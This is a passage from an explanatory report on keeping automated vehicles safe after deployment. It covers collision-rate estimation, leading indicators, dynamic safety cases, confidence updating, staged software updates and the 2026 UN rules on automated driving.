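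Suppose a fleet records 1,000 peaks above 0.5 in a million kilometres, and σ is 0.05. If ξ is very close to zero, the formula approaches e^(−10), so the company could estimate a rate of one unavoidable collision in 22 million km after driving only one million. But the estimate depends heavily on ξ. It is one collision in 3.3 million km if ξ is 0.05 and one in about a billion if ξ is −0.05. At −0.1, such collisions are impossible. With 1,000 peaks, the 95% margin of error for ξ is about 0.06 either way, so the company could not rule out either 3.3 million or a billion.

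Real data have given more encouraging results. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson estimated a collision rate from 250,000 km of driving by human test drivers, and it was reasonable compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. However, the estimate depended on how they fitted the curve. When they used only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung considers this plausible because they were trained test drivers, but their training also makes the crash statistics a loose check on the method.

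The measure of closeness matters too. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, a thesis by Åsljung and Fredriksson, found that with field data the best results came from measuring how close a car is to the point where it can no longer avoid a collision.

Åsljung then simulated a fleet monitor for cars that had adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, as other vehicles cut in front of them. The monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than one that counted collisions, and so exposed people to significantly less risk. But one version of the brake threat number, which assumed that each vehicle would keep its current acceleration, registered four times as many failures as a version calculated afterwards from the vehicles' actual movements. A company using the first version might withdraw safe software.

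The thesis covers only collisions with other vehicles and calls for a larger field test. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) have since applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars and estimated the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals account for chance variation in the data, but they rely on the assumption that the fitted curve also holds for events more severe than any recorded.

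*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that this assumption is strong and hard to verify. It considers near-miss measures reliable for ranking situations by danger but not for estimating absolute risk, partly because many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely. Extrapolation also fails when crashes do not develop out of near misses. For example, if a car never detects a pedestrian, its own record will show no need to brake, and the brake threat number will stay at zero until impact. Åsljung therefore wants measures that register some threat in every kind of situation that could lead to a failure.

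### Do early signs predict serious harm?

The largest recent test, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking in ordinary traffic, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, after adjustment for factors such as road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

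The relationship is statistically clear, but its size differs greatly between the two states. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data came from a single month, September 2025, while the crashes happened over several years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the finding to stable features such as road layout and local driving habits. A company could use the finding to decide which junctions deserve attention, but the study does not show that a rise in hard braking after a software update means more crashes. It provides even less evidence about deaths, because it did not separate crashes by severity.

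*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They applied extreme value theory to data from automated vehicles' sensors. Their estimates are of the risk on those roads, not the safety of the driving software.

Such estimates are hard to check against real crashes. One of the three accuracy measures in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if it falls within the Poisson confidence interval of the actual annual number of crashes. For a site with two crashes in a year, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so predictions of one crash every four years and seven crashes a year would both count as correct.

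For automated cars, the best evidence comes from lagging indicators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. This is good evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't show which early sign would have warned of a serious crash. None of these studies compares an automated fleet's leading indicators with later deaths or serious injuries. Until one does, a worsening leading indicator is a good reason to investigate or restrict the cars, but an improving one is weak evidence that they have become safer.

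### When an indicator misleads

A company that monitors many places will often find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose it divides a city into 50 districts and expects four near misses a week in each. The probability that at least one district will record nine or more in a given week by chance alone is 66%. The count in that district will probably fall the following week whatever the company does, so even a useless repair can seem to have worked. Engineers should leave out the week that raised the alarm and judge the repair on new data, preferably against similar districts where they changed nothing. Some changes are real but harmless, such as unusual costumes during a carnival. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a method that responds only to changes that make a system perform worse.

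Averages mislead when the mix of driving changes. For example, a fleet might do half its driving at night and have 2 near misses per million km by day and 6 at night, an average of 4. If a year later the rates have risen to 2.5 and 7.5 but only a quarter of the driving is at night, the average falls to 3.75, even though both rates are 25% higher. The company can see the deterioration by applying the new rates to the old mix, which gives an average of 5.

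Burton and McDermid want separate risk criteria for different scenarios for this reason. Waymo's researchers make similar adjustments when they compare its cars with human drivers. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues constructed separate human crash rates for different times because people crash more often at night, especially at weekends. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matched vehicle types, road types and locations, and separated crashes into 11 groups. However, each group then contains fewer events. A company whose fleet has 1.5 hazardous events a year cannot usefully divide them among ten conditions, so it has to rely on more frequent events for this kind of comparison.

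Near a tipping point, an indicator can look normal until shortly before the system fails. Suppose driverless cars ask a remote operator for help when they get stuck, and the operator can handle an average of 100 requests an hour. In a standard model of queues with random arrivals and handling times, the average time to resolve a request is 1/(100 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number of requests per hour. This is 3 minutes at 80 requests an hour, 6 minutes at 90, and an hour at 99, with stranded cars blocking the streets. An alarm set at 10 minutes would leave little time to respond. The company should instead monitor spare capacity and take cars out of service when requests pass, say, 80 an hour. This works for a bottleneck that engineers know about, but not for tipping points that emerge from unexpected interactions. Researchers are still studying how to recognize the early signs of those.

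Indicators can also improve because people have started trying to improve the numbers. In California, companies that test driverless cars report how often a human had to take over from the software. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a consultant, says that companies now use these figures to boast of thousands of miles between interventions. Citing Koopman, the essay calls the measure almost meaningless, because the result depends on how ambitiously a company tests, which takeovers it counts as relevant to safety and how much risk it tolerates. A company could improve its score by staying on easy roads, or by telling its safety drivers to wait a second longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

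NCC Group's remedy is to require companies to support a broad safety claim with a structured argument and evidence about particular kinds of accident, and to have regulators check that nobody can manipulate the measures. It also helps to track pairs of indicators that are hard to improve together by cheating. If safety drivers wait longer before intervening, they will intervene less often, but near misses per kilometre should rise. A regulator who sees both changes should ask what instructions the company has given its drivers.

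## How is a safety case kept valid after deployment?

Once a safety performance indicator (SPI) shows that a claim in the safety case has failed, the company has to work out which other claims depend on it, how much confidence in them remains, and what to change.

A safety case can go out of date when the things it depends on change. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, lists what a safety argument typically depends on, including a particular design, a description of the environment, a list of hazards and an estimate of the risk from each. The claim that an extra safeguard was not worth its cost can also go out of date, because a radar that was too expensive at release may be cheap five years later. Procedures change too. Habli shows pages from the Boeing 757's quick reference handbook, a set of checklists for pilots, next to the same pages with pilots' annotations. If analysts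 assessed the printed checklist and crews follow the annotated one, the safety case no longer covers what the crews do.

### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting the safety case to data from operation, so that people could correct it before an accident exposed the mistake. The process has four steps:

1. *Identify*: find the weak points in the argument, and link each one to something measurable.
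2. *Monitor*: collect data on those quantities.
3. *Analyse*: check the data against thresholds and update the confidence in each claim.
4. *Respond*: change the system, its environment or the safety case.

Software can do part of the last step by following rules that engineers write in advance. In Habli's first example, an argument assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If traffic exceeds that density, the software removes every part of the argument that relies on the assumption. In the second example, if confidence in a claim falls below a limit, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence behind it.

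Software can apply the first rule without human judgement by following the links from an assumption to everything that depends on it. But this only leaves a gap in the argument, and somebody still has to decide whether aircraft may keep flying in the heavier traffic. ENTRUST, the method for self-adaptive software described earlier, automates more of the work because its engineers specified in advance which calculations would fill each gap.

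A car's safety case may need revision because the car's surroundings change, even if the original argument was valid. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises a stricter, traditional view, in which the need to update an argument after operation shows that it was invalid to begin with. This suspicion of revision is partly justified, because a company that can edit its safety case at any time can also raise a threshold after each violation. The company should therefore keep every old version and the reason for each change, so that an auditor can check whether the change was a justified correction or an excuse for a violation.

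### What would defeat each claim?

Habli leaves open how to choose the weak points that most need monitoring. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose asking, before release, what could happen in use to defeat each element of the argument. They call the result an *operational dialectic argument*, which sets out possible objections alongside the supporting evidence. For each objection, engineers decide what to monitor and what result should trigger a review.

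Their example is the part of a driverless car that detects objects:

| Claim before release | What would defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Over 10% more misses per 1,000 miles than in tests |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, colours and surfaces in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
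| The test platform represents the real car | Someone changes the car | New sensors, processors and other physical changes | Notice of a modification |
| Sound development produced the software | The car runs different software | The version number | An unapproved version |

Some of these monitors are sensors, and others are office procedures, such as a rule requiring workshops to report modifications. Engineers who used only the data the car already recorded could easily overlook the need for workshop reports.

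The 10% trigger is deliberately early. In the example, the detector exceeded the safety requirement by a wide margin in tests, so it still meets the requirement after a 10% increase in misses. But the increase suggests that the tests were a poor predictor of performance on the road.

However, the company has to collect enough data before it applies this trigger. A detector that missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests would miss 3 or more in about a third of 1,000-mile periods, even if its performance had not changed. By the earlier Poisson calculation, the fleet must drive about 135,000 miles before the probability of a 10% excess by chance alone falls below 5%. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 km a day would cover that in about a week.

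After a trigger, engineers assess which parts of the safety case it affects. A rise in missed pedestrians might mean that the tests were unrepresentative, conditions have changed, a component is deteriorating or the trigger was badly chosen. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. The company must then either act or write a *rebuttal*, a documented reason why the system is still safe enough. For instance, other sensors may be detecting the pedestrians that the camera misses, or the misses may come from freak weather unlikely to return.

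Without rebuttals, every faulty trigger would stop the fleet, but a company can also use them to dismiss a real problem. One precaution is to treat each rebuttal as a new claim with its own monitor. For example, if engineers blame freak weather, they should count how often that weather occurs from then on.

The method starts from the existing argument, so it is less likely to produce a monitor for a danger that nobody considered. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy partly make up for this by including operators' incident reports and regular reviews of the whole case. Habli is fairly optimistic about such dangers, saying that almost all theories of safety indicate that accidents are rarely total surprises and that the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority.

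### Updating confidence with Bayes' theorem

A trigger shows that a claim needs attention but not how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, calculate the change in risk for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centre line of the runway. If the network loses track of the line, for example because the markings are hidden, a safeguard should stop the aircraft from relying on the network's estimates.

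In 32 hypothetical tests before release, the safeguard works 24 times and fails 8 times. Denney and Pai represent this record with a *Beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is 24/32, or 75%. They update the curve by adding new successes and failures to the old counts.

Now suppose the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway faster and lets the network stay in control longer before the safeguard acts. Over the next 10 taxi operations, the safeguard fails 4 times by its original definition. The estimate becomes (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71.4%. Denney and Pai insist on keeping the original definition of failure. If the operator redefined a late response as a success, the record would show no change.

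They then enter the new figure, along with an updated estimate of how often the markings are hidden, into a model of how an accident could develop. The probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the official risk category stays at "low". If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure. This exceeds the approved limit, even if no accident has happened.

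Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening of safeguards *practical drift*. It is the hidden decay that Rasmussen described, and the company can measure it using the ratio of current to approved risk.

The example also shows that ten operations provide little evidence. Denney and Pai set the alarm at more than 2 failures in 10, but a safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would trigger it in 47% of such samples. They also count the 6 operations without a failure as successes for the safeguard, although they assume that the markings were hidden in only 4 of the 10, so the safeguard may not have been needed in the other 6. Counting only the 4 failures would lower the estimate to 67%. A company therefore has to record how often each safeguard was needed, as well as how often it failed.

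### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Bayesian updating of this kind takes the test results at face value. *Subjective logic* is a way of calculating that also allows for doubts about the evidence. It divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The uncertainty and the estimated success rate follow the formulas that Herd and colleagues used in CUBICS. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the other two parts are usually

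belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2).

The estimated success rate is therefore the belief plus half the uncertainty.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to combine a test result with doubts about the test. A detector's *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. Suppose a detector finds 39,800 pedestrians in a test and misses 200, which gives a recall of 99.5%, and the company's target is 98%. However, the engineers have only 99% trust in the labels that show where the pedestrians were, and 99.5% trust that the images represent real roads. To allow for this, they multiply belief and disbelief by 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, and assign the remainder to uncertainty:

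| | Test result alone | With doubts about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 99.495% | 98.01% |
| Disbelief | 0.500% | 0.49% |
| Uncertainty | 0.005% | 1.50% |
| Estimated recall | 99.5% | 98.76% |
| Lower 95% confidence bound | 99.4% | 96.9% |

The estimate has fallen by less than one percentage point, but the lower bound has dropped below the target. The 40,000 results now provide only as much evidence as about 130 fully trusted ones. Testing on millions more images from the same source would hardly help, because the 1.5% uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of images. The engineers should check the labels and collect images from places they have neglected.

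Herd and Burton tried their method on a system that recognises traffic signs and found that single performance figures tend to be too optimistic. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, reports in an article about this work that the measured recall was 98%, but a cautious estimate from the test alone was 96%. The estimate fell to about 95% after the researchers accounted for the model's *calibration*, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

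### Reacting quickly to bad news

Under Bayes' theorem, a few failures barely reduce confidence in a claim with a long record of success. Herd and Heinemann deliberately departed from the theorem so that confidence drops at once after a violation.

Their cone detector produces a new SPI result every ten camera frames. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within range. The update has two stages. *Cumulative fusion* adds the new evidence to the old, and then the *refuting challenger* moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the violations.

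For example, a claim supported by 95 successes and 5 failures has a belief of 93.1%. If the next ten frames contain two violations, fusion brings the totals to 103 successes and 7 failures and lowers the belief to 92.0%. The SPI result for those ten frames has a disbelief of 2/12. If the second stage moves that share of the fused belief, 76.6% remains. Ordinary Bayesian updating would have lowered the estimated success rate only from 94.1% to 92.9%.

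Herd and Heinemann showed the effect in three simulated drives:

- In the first, violations accumulated. Uncertainty fell and disbelief rose, so the system became more certain that the claim was weak.
- In the second, there were no violations. Uncertainty fell gradually and belief rose.
- The third was a short drive at night. It supplied too little evidence to remove the uncertainty, which indicated a need for more data.

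These results show that the formula behaves as intended, not that low confidence predicts danger on the road. Belief may also recover too quickly. In the example above, it would return to its old level after 27 sets of ten frames without a violation. At ten frames a second, that takes 27 seconds, and the frames may all show the same few cones. Herd and Heinemann assume that the sets are independent and plan to relax this assumption. Until they do, a company could count each stretch of roadworks once instead of every frame.

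Denney and Pai estimate how much the probability of an accident has changed, which helps a company decide whether it may keep operating. Herd and Heinemann produce a sensitive alarm for one claim, and their figure is no longer a probability in the ordinary sense. They regard the two methods as complementary.

### What should the company change?

If an opinion has high uncertainty, the company mainly needs better evidence, as in the night drive and recall examples. If it has high disbelief, there is already good evidence of a problem, and the company needs to change the car or how people use it.

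A technical change, such as retraining the detector, may remove the cause but takes time, and monitoring continues throughout. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest lowering the speed or avoiding certain conditions in the meantime, and in an extreme case grounding the fleet. Engineers should state these limits at the top of the safety case, because every claim below them holds only within the narrower ODD.

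Sometimes the best response is a new operating procedure. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, engineers review the safety case if a camera has gone more than six months without calibration, or if its images drift faster than the designers assumed. Suppose cameras in a hot city drift out of tolerance after two months. The company could calibrate them every month without changing the software. But the safety case then depends on the workshops, so the company should track the share of cars they calibrate on time. It should also ask the mechanics whether the new schedule is practical, since people will soon annotate an impractical procedure, as they did in the pilots' handbook.

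Similarly, a company that relies more on remote operators after a problem with roadworks must show that it has enough of them and that they have practised the task. Herd and Heinemann list extra human oversight as one of the responses for safety managers. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the company does not keep imposing and lifting the same restriction. For a serious hazard such as late braking in low sun, the company should impose the restriction at once but wait for persistent evidence before lifting it.

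Good results could also justify fewer restrictions. Denney and Pai want their framework to eventually show which safeguards an operator may relax without making the system less safe. So far, they have mainly worked out how to measure the change in risk.

### Updating the software without starting again

Each repair changes the system, so the old safety case may no longer apply. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case requires many others. The hard part is finding these further changes in poorly structured documents.

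Suppose engineers retrain a pedestrian detector. They have to repeat its tests, but the new network may also run more slowly, which affects the claim about braking distance, and it may use more memory on a computer it shares with the steering software. The old limit for camera drift may no longer be right, because it came from experiments with the previous network. In an *impact analysis*, engineers follow the links from the changed component to every claim and piece of evidence that relies on it, then recheck those and keep the rest.

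This is easier if the safety case consists of modules with explicit assumptions about one another, as in compositional assurance. For example, if the braking module assumes only that the detector reports a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds, engineers can keep the braking argument as long as the new network meets that limit. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) combines such modules with checks of their assumptions during use. The approach is meant for convoys of vehicles and teams of robots, which can combine their functions in too many ways for engineers to assess every combination in advance.

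Many applications rely on another company's AI model, which may change without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). If it does, the company that wrote the safety case won't know to start an impact analysis. That company could ask for fixed versions in its contract, or run the same tests every day to detect a change.

Analysis on paper will miss some effects, so companies also introduce updates in stages. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a staged process on a simulated robot arm. The process checks whether the rest of the system can still call each new version, whether existing safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has become worse, and whether the robot can still stop or return to the old version. The new version first runs in isolation. It then runs "in shadow",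 receiving live data and computing commands while the old version stays in control. It takes over only after that, and monitoring continues.

Over six rounds of updates, repeated with 15 random starting points, the results were:

| | Immediate replacement | Staged process |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 60% by the last round | None |

Shadow running revealed 40% of the harmful changes that tests in isolation had missed, which is a strong argument for including it, though the staged process also reduced performance somewhat. The finding that no unsafe versions got through is less conclusive. If there was one update per round, or 90 in all, a process that let through 3% of unsafe versions would still have had about a 6% chance of letting none through. When problems appeared after activation, returning to the old version failed in about one case in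 five, so a company can't rely on it always working.

Shadow running is less informative for cars. Engineers can see that the new software would have pulled out at a junction, but not how the approaching driver would have reacted. To find out, they have to run a simulation or let the new version drive, and a cautious company would start with a few cars.

Schleiß, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, connect these updates to the monitors inside the car. When a system detects that it is exposed to an unknown hazard, they want it to react immediately and also start a redesign process.

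### Is a figure like 98.76% meaningful?

A critic could object that such calculations make guesses look precise. The recall example depends on two trust values that somebody had to choose, and on the convention of adding half the uncertainty to the belief. Adding half means assuming that a test the engineers don't trust tells them nothing, so that success and failure are equally likely. If they assumed a 90% success rate instead, the estimate would be 99.4%, and the lower bound would rise from 96.9% to about 98%. That is almost exactly the target, so the choice of convention could decide whether the detector passes.

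Researchers in the field accept part of this objection. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how performance figures relate to safety requirements, or how to choose suitable targets. Denney and Pai call doubts about using their calculations for rare events "legitimate" and partly answer them by comparing risks instead of relying on absolute values. If the model underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the ratio of new to old risk is still correct. The comparison works only if the error factor stays the same. For example, a model that leaves out the effect of fog on two safeguards at once may become less accurate as the operator relaxes those safeguards.

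Herd and Burton defend subjective logic differently. Engineers already put numbers into safety cases, and a recall of 99.5% on its own doesn't show any of the doubts about the labels and images. Subjective logic at least makes engineers write these doubts down, so that others can challenge them. Herd and Burton also describe an alternative without probabilities, in which engineers list the reasons for doubting a claim and count how many they have eliminated. If they have eliminated three out of five, they record 3/5, which doesn't mean that the claim is 60% likely to be true. But the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

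The defence justifies using the numbers to find weak claims and to notice when they get weaker, but not letting a car onto the road because a figure has passed 98%. Engineers can repeat the calculation with different trust values and conventions to see whether these choices change the decision. If they do, as they might in the recall example, people should make the decision openly and explain their reasons.

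Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex machine learning, such as a camera system that detects obstacles. Measuring confidence in each claim precisely would not settle that debate, because the list of claims might still be incomplete.

### Use outside prototypes

Organisations have long updated safety cases by hand. British defence policy requires the teams that supply equipment to maintain a safety case throughout the equipment's life (ASEMS Online, *Safety Cases*, 2023). New systems in Britain's nuclear and rail industries also need a safety case for approval, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. They add that supporters have defended safety cases with theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments".

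Automatic links between operating data and the argument are much rarer. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, finds that practical applications "remain scarce". Denney and Pai have built a preliminary version into their software tool, AdvoCATE. It imports data from simulations or sensors and displays each indicator in green or red next to the claim it supports. Their taxiing figures are illustrative, and they say real use would require fitting the framework into the safety management systems that airlines and manufacturers already have. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy worked through a simplified example and were planning case studies with independent engineers. Herd and Heinemann ran their tests in simulators, as did Qin and colleagues. None of these studies tests whether a dynamic safety case reveals a dangerous assumption sooner than ordinary periodic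 reviews do.

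## How do regulators watch deployed systems and revise their rules?

A regulator usually has to decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers before the cars have driven far enough to prove that they are safe. Burton and McDermid give it three options: apply existing standards, accept other measures that provide equivalent safety, or prohibit the system. To help it choose, they use *systematic task complexity*, which is essentially how complex the machine's task is in the surroundings where it operates. Following other vehicles through a motorway jam, as BMW's system does, is fairly simple. A robotaxi in a city centre meets ambulances, street parties and police officers who wave it through a red light. Existing standards don't cover all of these situations, so the robotaxi's maker has to persuade the regulator that other measures provide equivalent safety.

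### Deploying on incomplete evidence

In 2020 Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed a condition for such decisions, which they called a *positive trust balance*. A company may deploy with less statistical proof than safety engineers would normally want if it has done a practicable amount of testing, engineered the car rigorously, built a strong safety culture and committed to learning from operation. Because confidence is lower at the start, the company must accept stricter monitoring with safety performance indicators.

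The argument for learning in use is that waiting also leads to deaths. Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury every 5 million km. A fleet of 100 robotaxis covers about 11 million km a year, a distance over which human drivers would cause 2.2 serious injuries. If the robotaxis are half as dangerous, they prevent about one injury a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would prevent 110. A regulator who waits for proof gives up that benefit. But if the robotaxis are twice as dangerous as human drivers, 100 of them cause about two extra injuries a year and 10,000 cause about 220.

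Starting with a small fleet limits the harm but slows the learning. A fleet of 100 cars that are twice as dangerous as human drivers has a 19% chance of causing two or fewer serious injuries in its first year, a number that would look ordinary. This is a reason to expand in steps, as Bishop and colleagues propose, and to track near misses as well as injuries.

The main objection is that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as the pedestrian in Tempe, whereas a patient in a drug trial agrees to take part and may benefit from the drug. Defenders of early deployment can reply that the public already shares the road with learner drivers, who are more dangerous than experienced ones. Scale weakens this comparison, because a software fault affects every car in the fleet on the same day, while a learner's bad habit affects only one.

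Koopman and Wagner's condition partly meets the objection, but regulators can check test records and designs much more easily than safety culture. A commitment to monitoring also isn't binding until the regulator makes it a condition of the permit. Early deployment is therefore much easier to defend where the regulator receives the monitoring data and can take cars off the road within days.

### Changing a permission or changing a rule

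A regulator that learns something from those data can change what one company may do under the existing rules, or change the rules for everyone.

California acted against a single company twice in 2023. In August, after a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. In October, after another Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Each decision took days or weeks and applied only to Cruise. Changing the DMV's rules took longer; the department published a proposal in April 2025, and the state approved the resulting rules on 28 April 2026.

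Regulators are mostly justified in changing one company's permissions faster than they change the rules. An order to one company can be temporary and needs evidence only about that company. A new rule also binds companies that have done nothing wrong, and a mistake in it affects all of them. But if a regulator only adjusts permissions, it may keep correcting one company after another for a fault that the rules allow.

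### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum that agrees on international vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which participating countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has closely aligned technical requirements but falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a regulation-tracking service, twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

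Neither text has the force of law everywhere yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework would enter into force in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months from the date of the notice, 30 July 2026, to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. The GTR does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must give notice and a reason if it decides it cannot.

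The standard in both texts is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley points out in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR, which took about ten years to finalise, does not turn this into a single number. A Japanese official told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records:

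- *A safety management system.* It must cover everything from development until after deployment, and auditors check it.
- *A safety case.* The manufacturer must show in it that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and must also show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
- *In-service monitoring and reporting.* The manufacturer must keep watching the cars after deployment and report what it finds.

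These requirements cover testing, engineering, management and feedback, and so come close to meeting Koopman and Wagner's condition. The experts also addressed culture. Their guidance proposals, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include one on how a company's safety policy should describe the ways it engages staff in a culture of safety.

### What manufacturers have to report

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences" and calls the result a regulatory feedback loop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* reports that experts have also prepared guidance with separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. Vehicles must carry a data storage system so that investigators can find out what the software was doing.

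The reports are supposed to reveal more than crashes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that monitoring should give an early indication when a system responds differently from the one that passed the approval tests. Suppose a car gave way to 99% of crossing pedestrians in those tests but gives way to 97% after a software update. Monitoring should reveal that the car now behaves differently from the one the authority approved, even if it has not hit anyone.

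Which events regulators learn about depends on how the rules define a reportable event. Some reporting thresholds refer to the trigger of the vehicle's event data recorder, a device that saves data from around the time of a crash. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA warned that several of the triggers used in heavy vehicles, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. By a simple momentum calculation, a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 50 km/h loses only about 0.1 km/h, or 0.2% of its speed, when it hits an 80 kg cyclist. A threshold based on deceleration alone would miss the collision, so the definition also has to count injuries or contact with a person.

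The standards body SAE raised a different point about the guidance in May 2026, proposing that a performance problem count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. Regulators would then not have to deal with every minor lapse. But the manufacturer, which has the data for that analysis, would have a large say in whether a problem is serious.

The authority's powers also have a geographical limit. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether paragraph 17 of the draft regulation, on the powers of approval authorities, applied to countries that accept another country's approval. The British delegate answered that it covered only the authority that grants the approval, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports. If a car approved by a Dutch authority keeps misreading Swiss road signs, the Swiss authority would have to turn to the Dutch one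 or use whatever powers its national law provides.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report data from use. But safety assessment in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026), which describes a European research project that is trying to build a working system.

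### Plans to revise the UN rules

The experts began listing changes to the rules before the forum had voted. Their list in papers from GlobalAutoRegs includes remote assistance, leading indicators, safety cases, the thresholds for software updates and the reporting duty. A new working group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its proposed terms of reference require draft amendments by January 2029. A separate workshop, which first met in October 2026, collects experience from countries that apply the rules and can pass proposals to the working group.

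Some problems are gaps between what the drafters meant and what they wrote. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. In May that year, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" include animals. Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours, and asked whether this would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

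Two proposals concern machine learning. Japan wants the working group to examine end-to-end systems because it worries that investigators may be unable to find the cause when one crashes. Burton and McDermid excluded such systems from their model. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through a company's processes for data, testing and change control. Companies would then not need a new approval each time they update a model, but nobody outside the company would check each update.

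The European Commission has tested possible leading indicators on an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead correctly distinguished a randomly chosen crash from a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. These results are useful for sorting recordings, but they do not show that a fleet with worse scores this year will have more crashes next year, which a regulator would need to know before writing a limit into the rules.

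Revision will be slow even with a fixed deadline. The present text was agreed in draft in January 2026 and put to a vote in June, and it can take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. On the same schedule, an amendment drafted in January 2029 would apply from about January 2030. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and said they should change as evidence accumulates.

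### The British design

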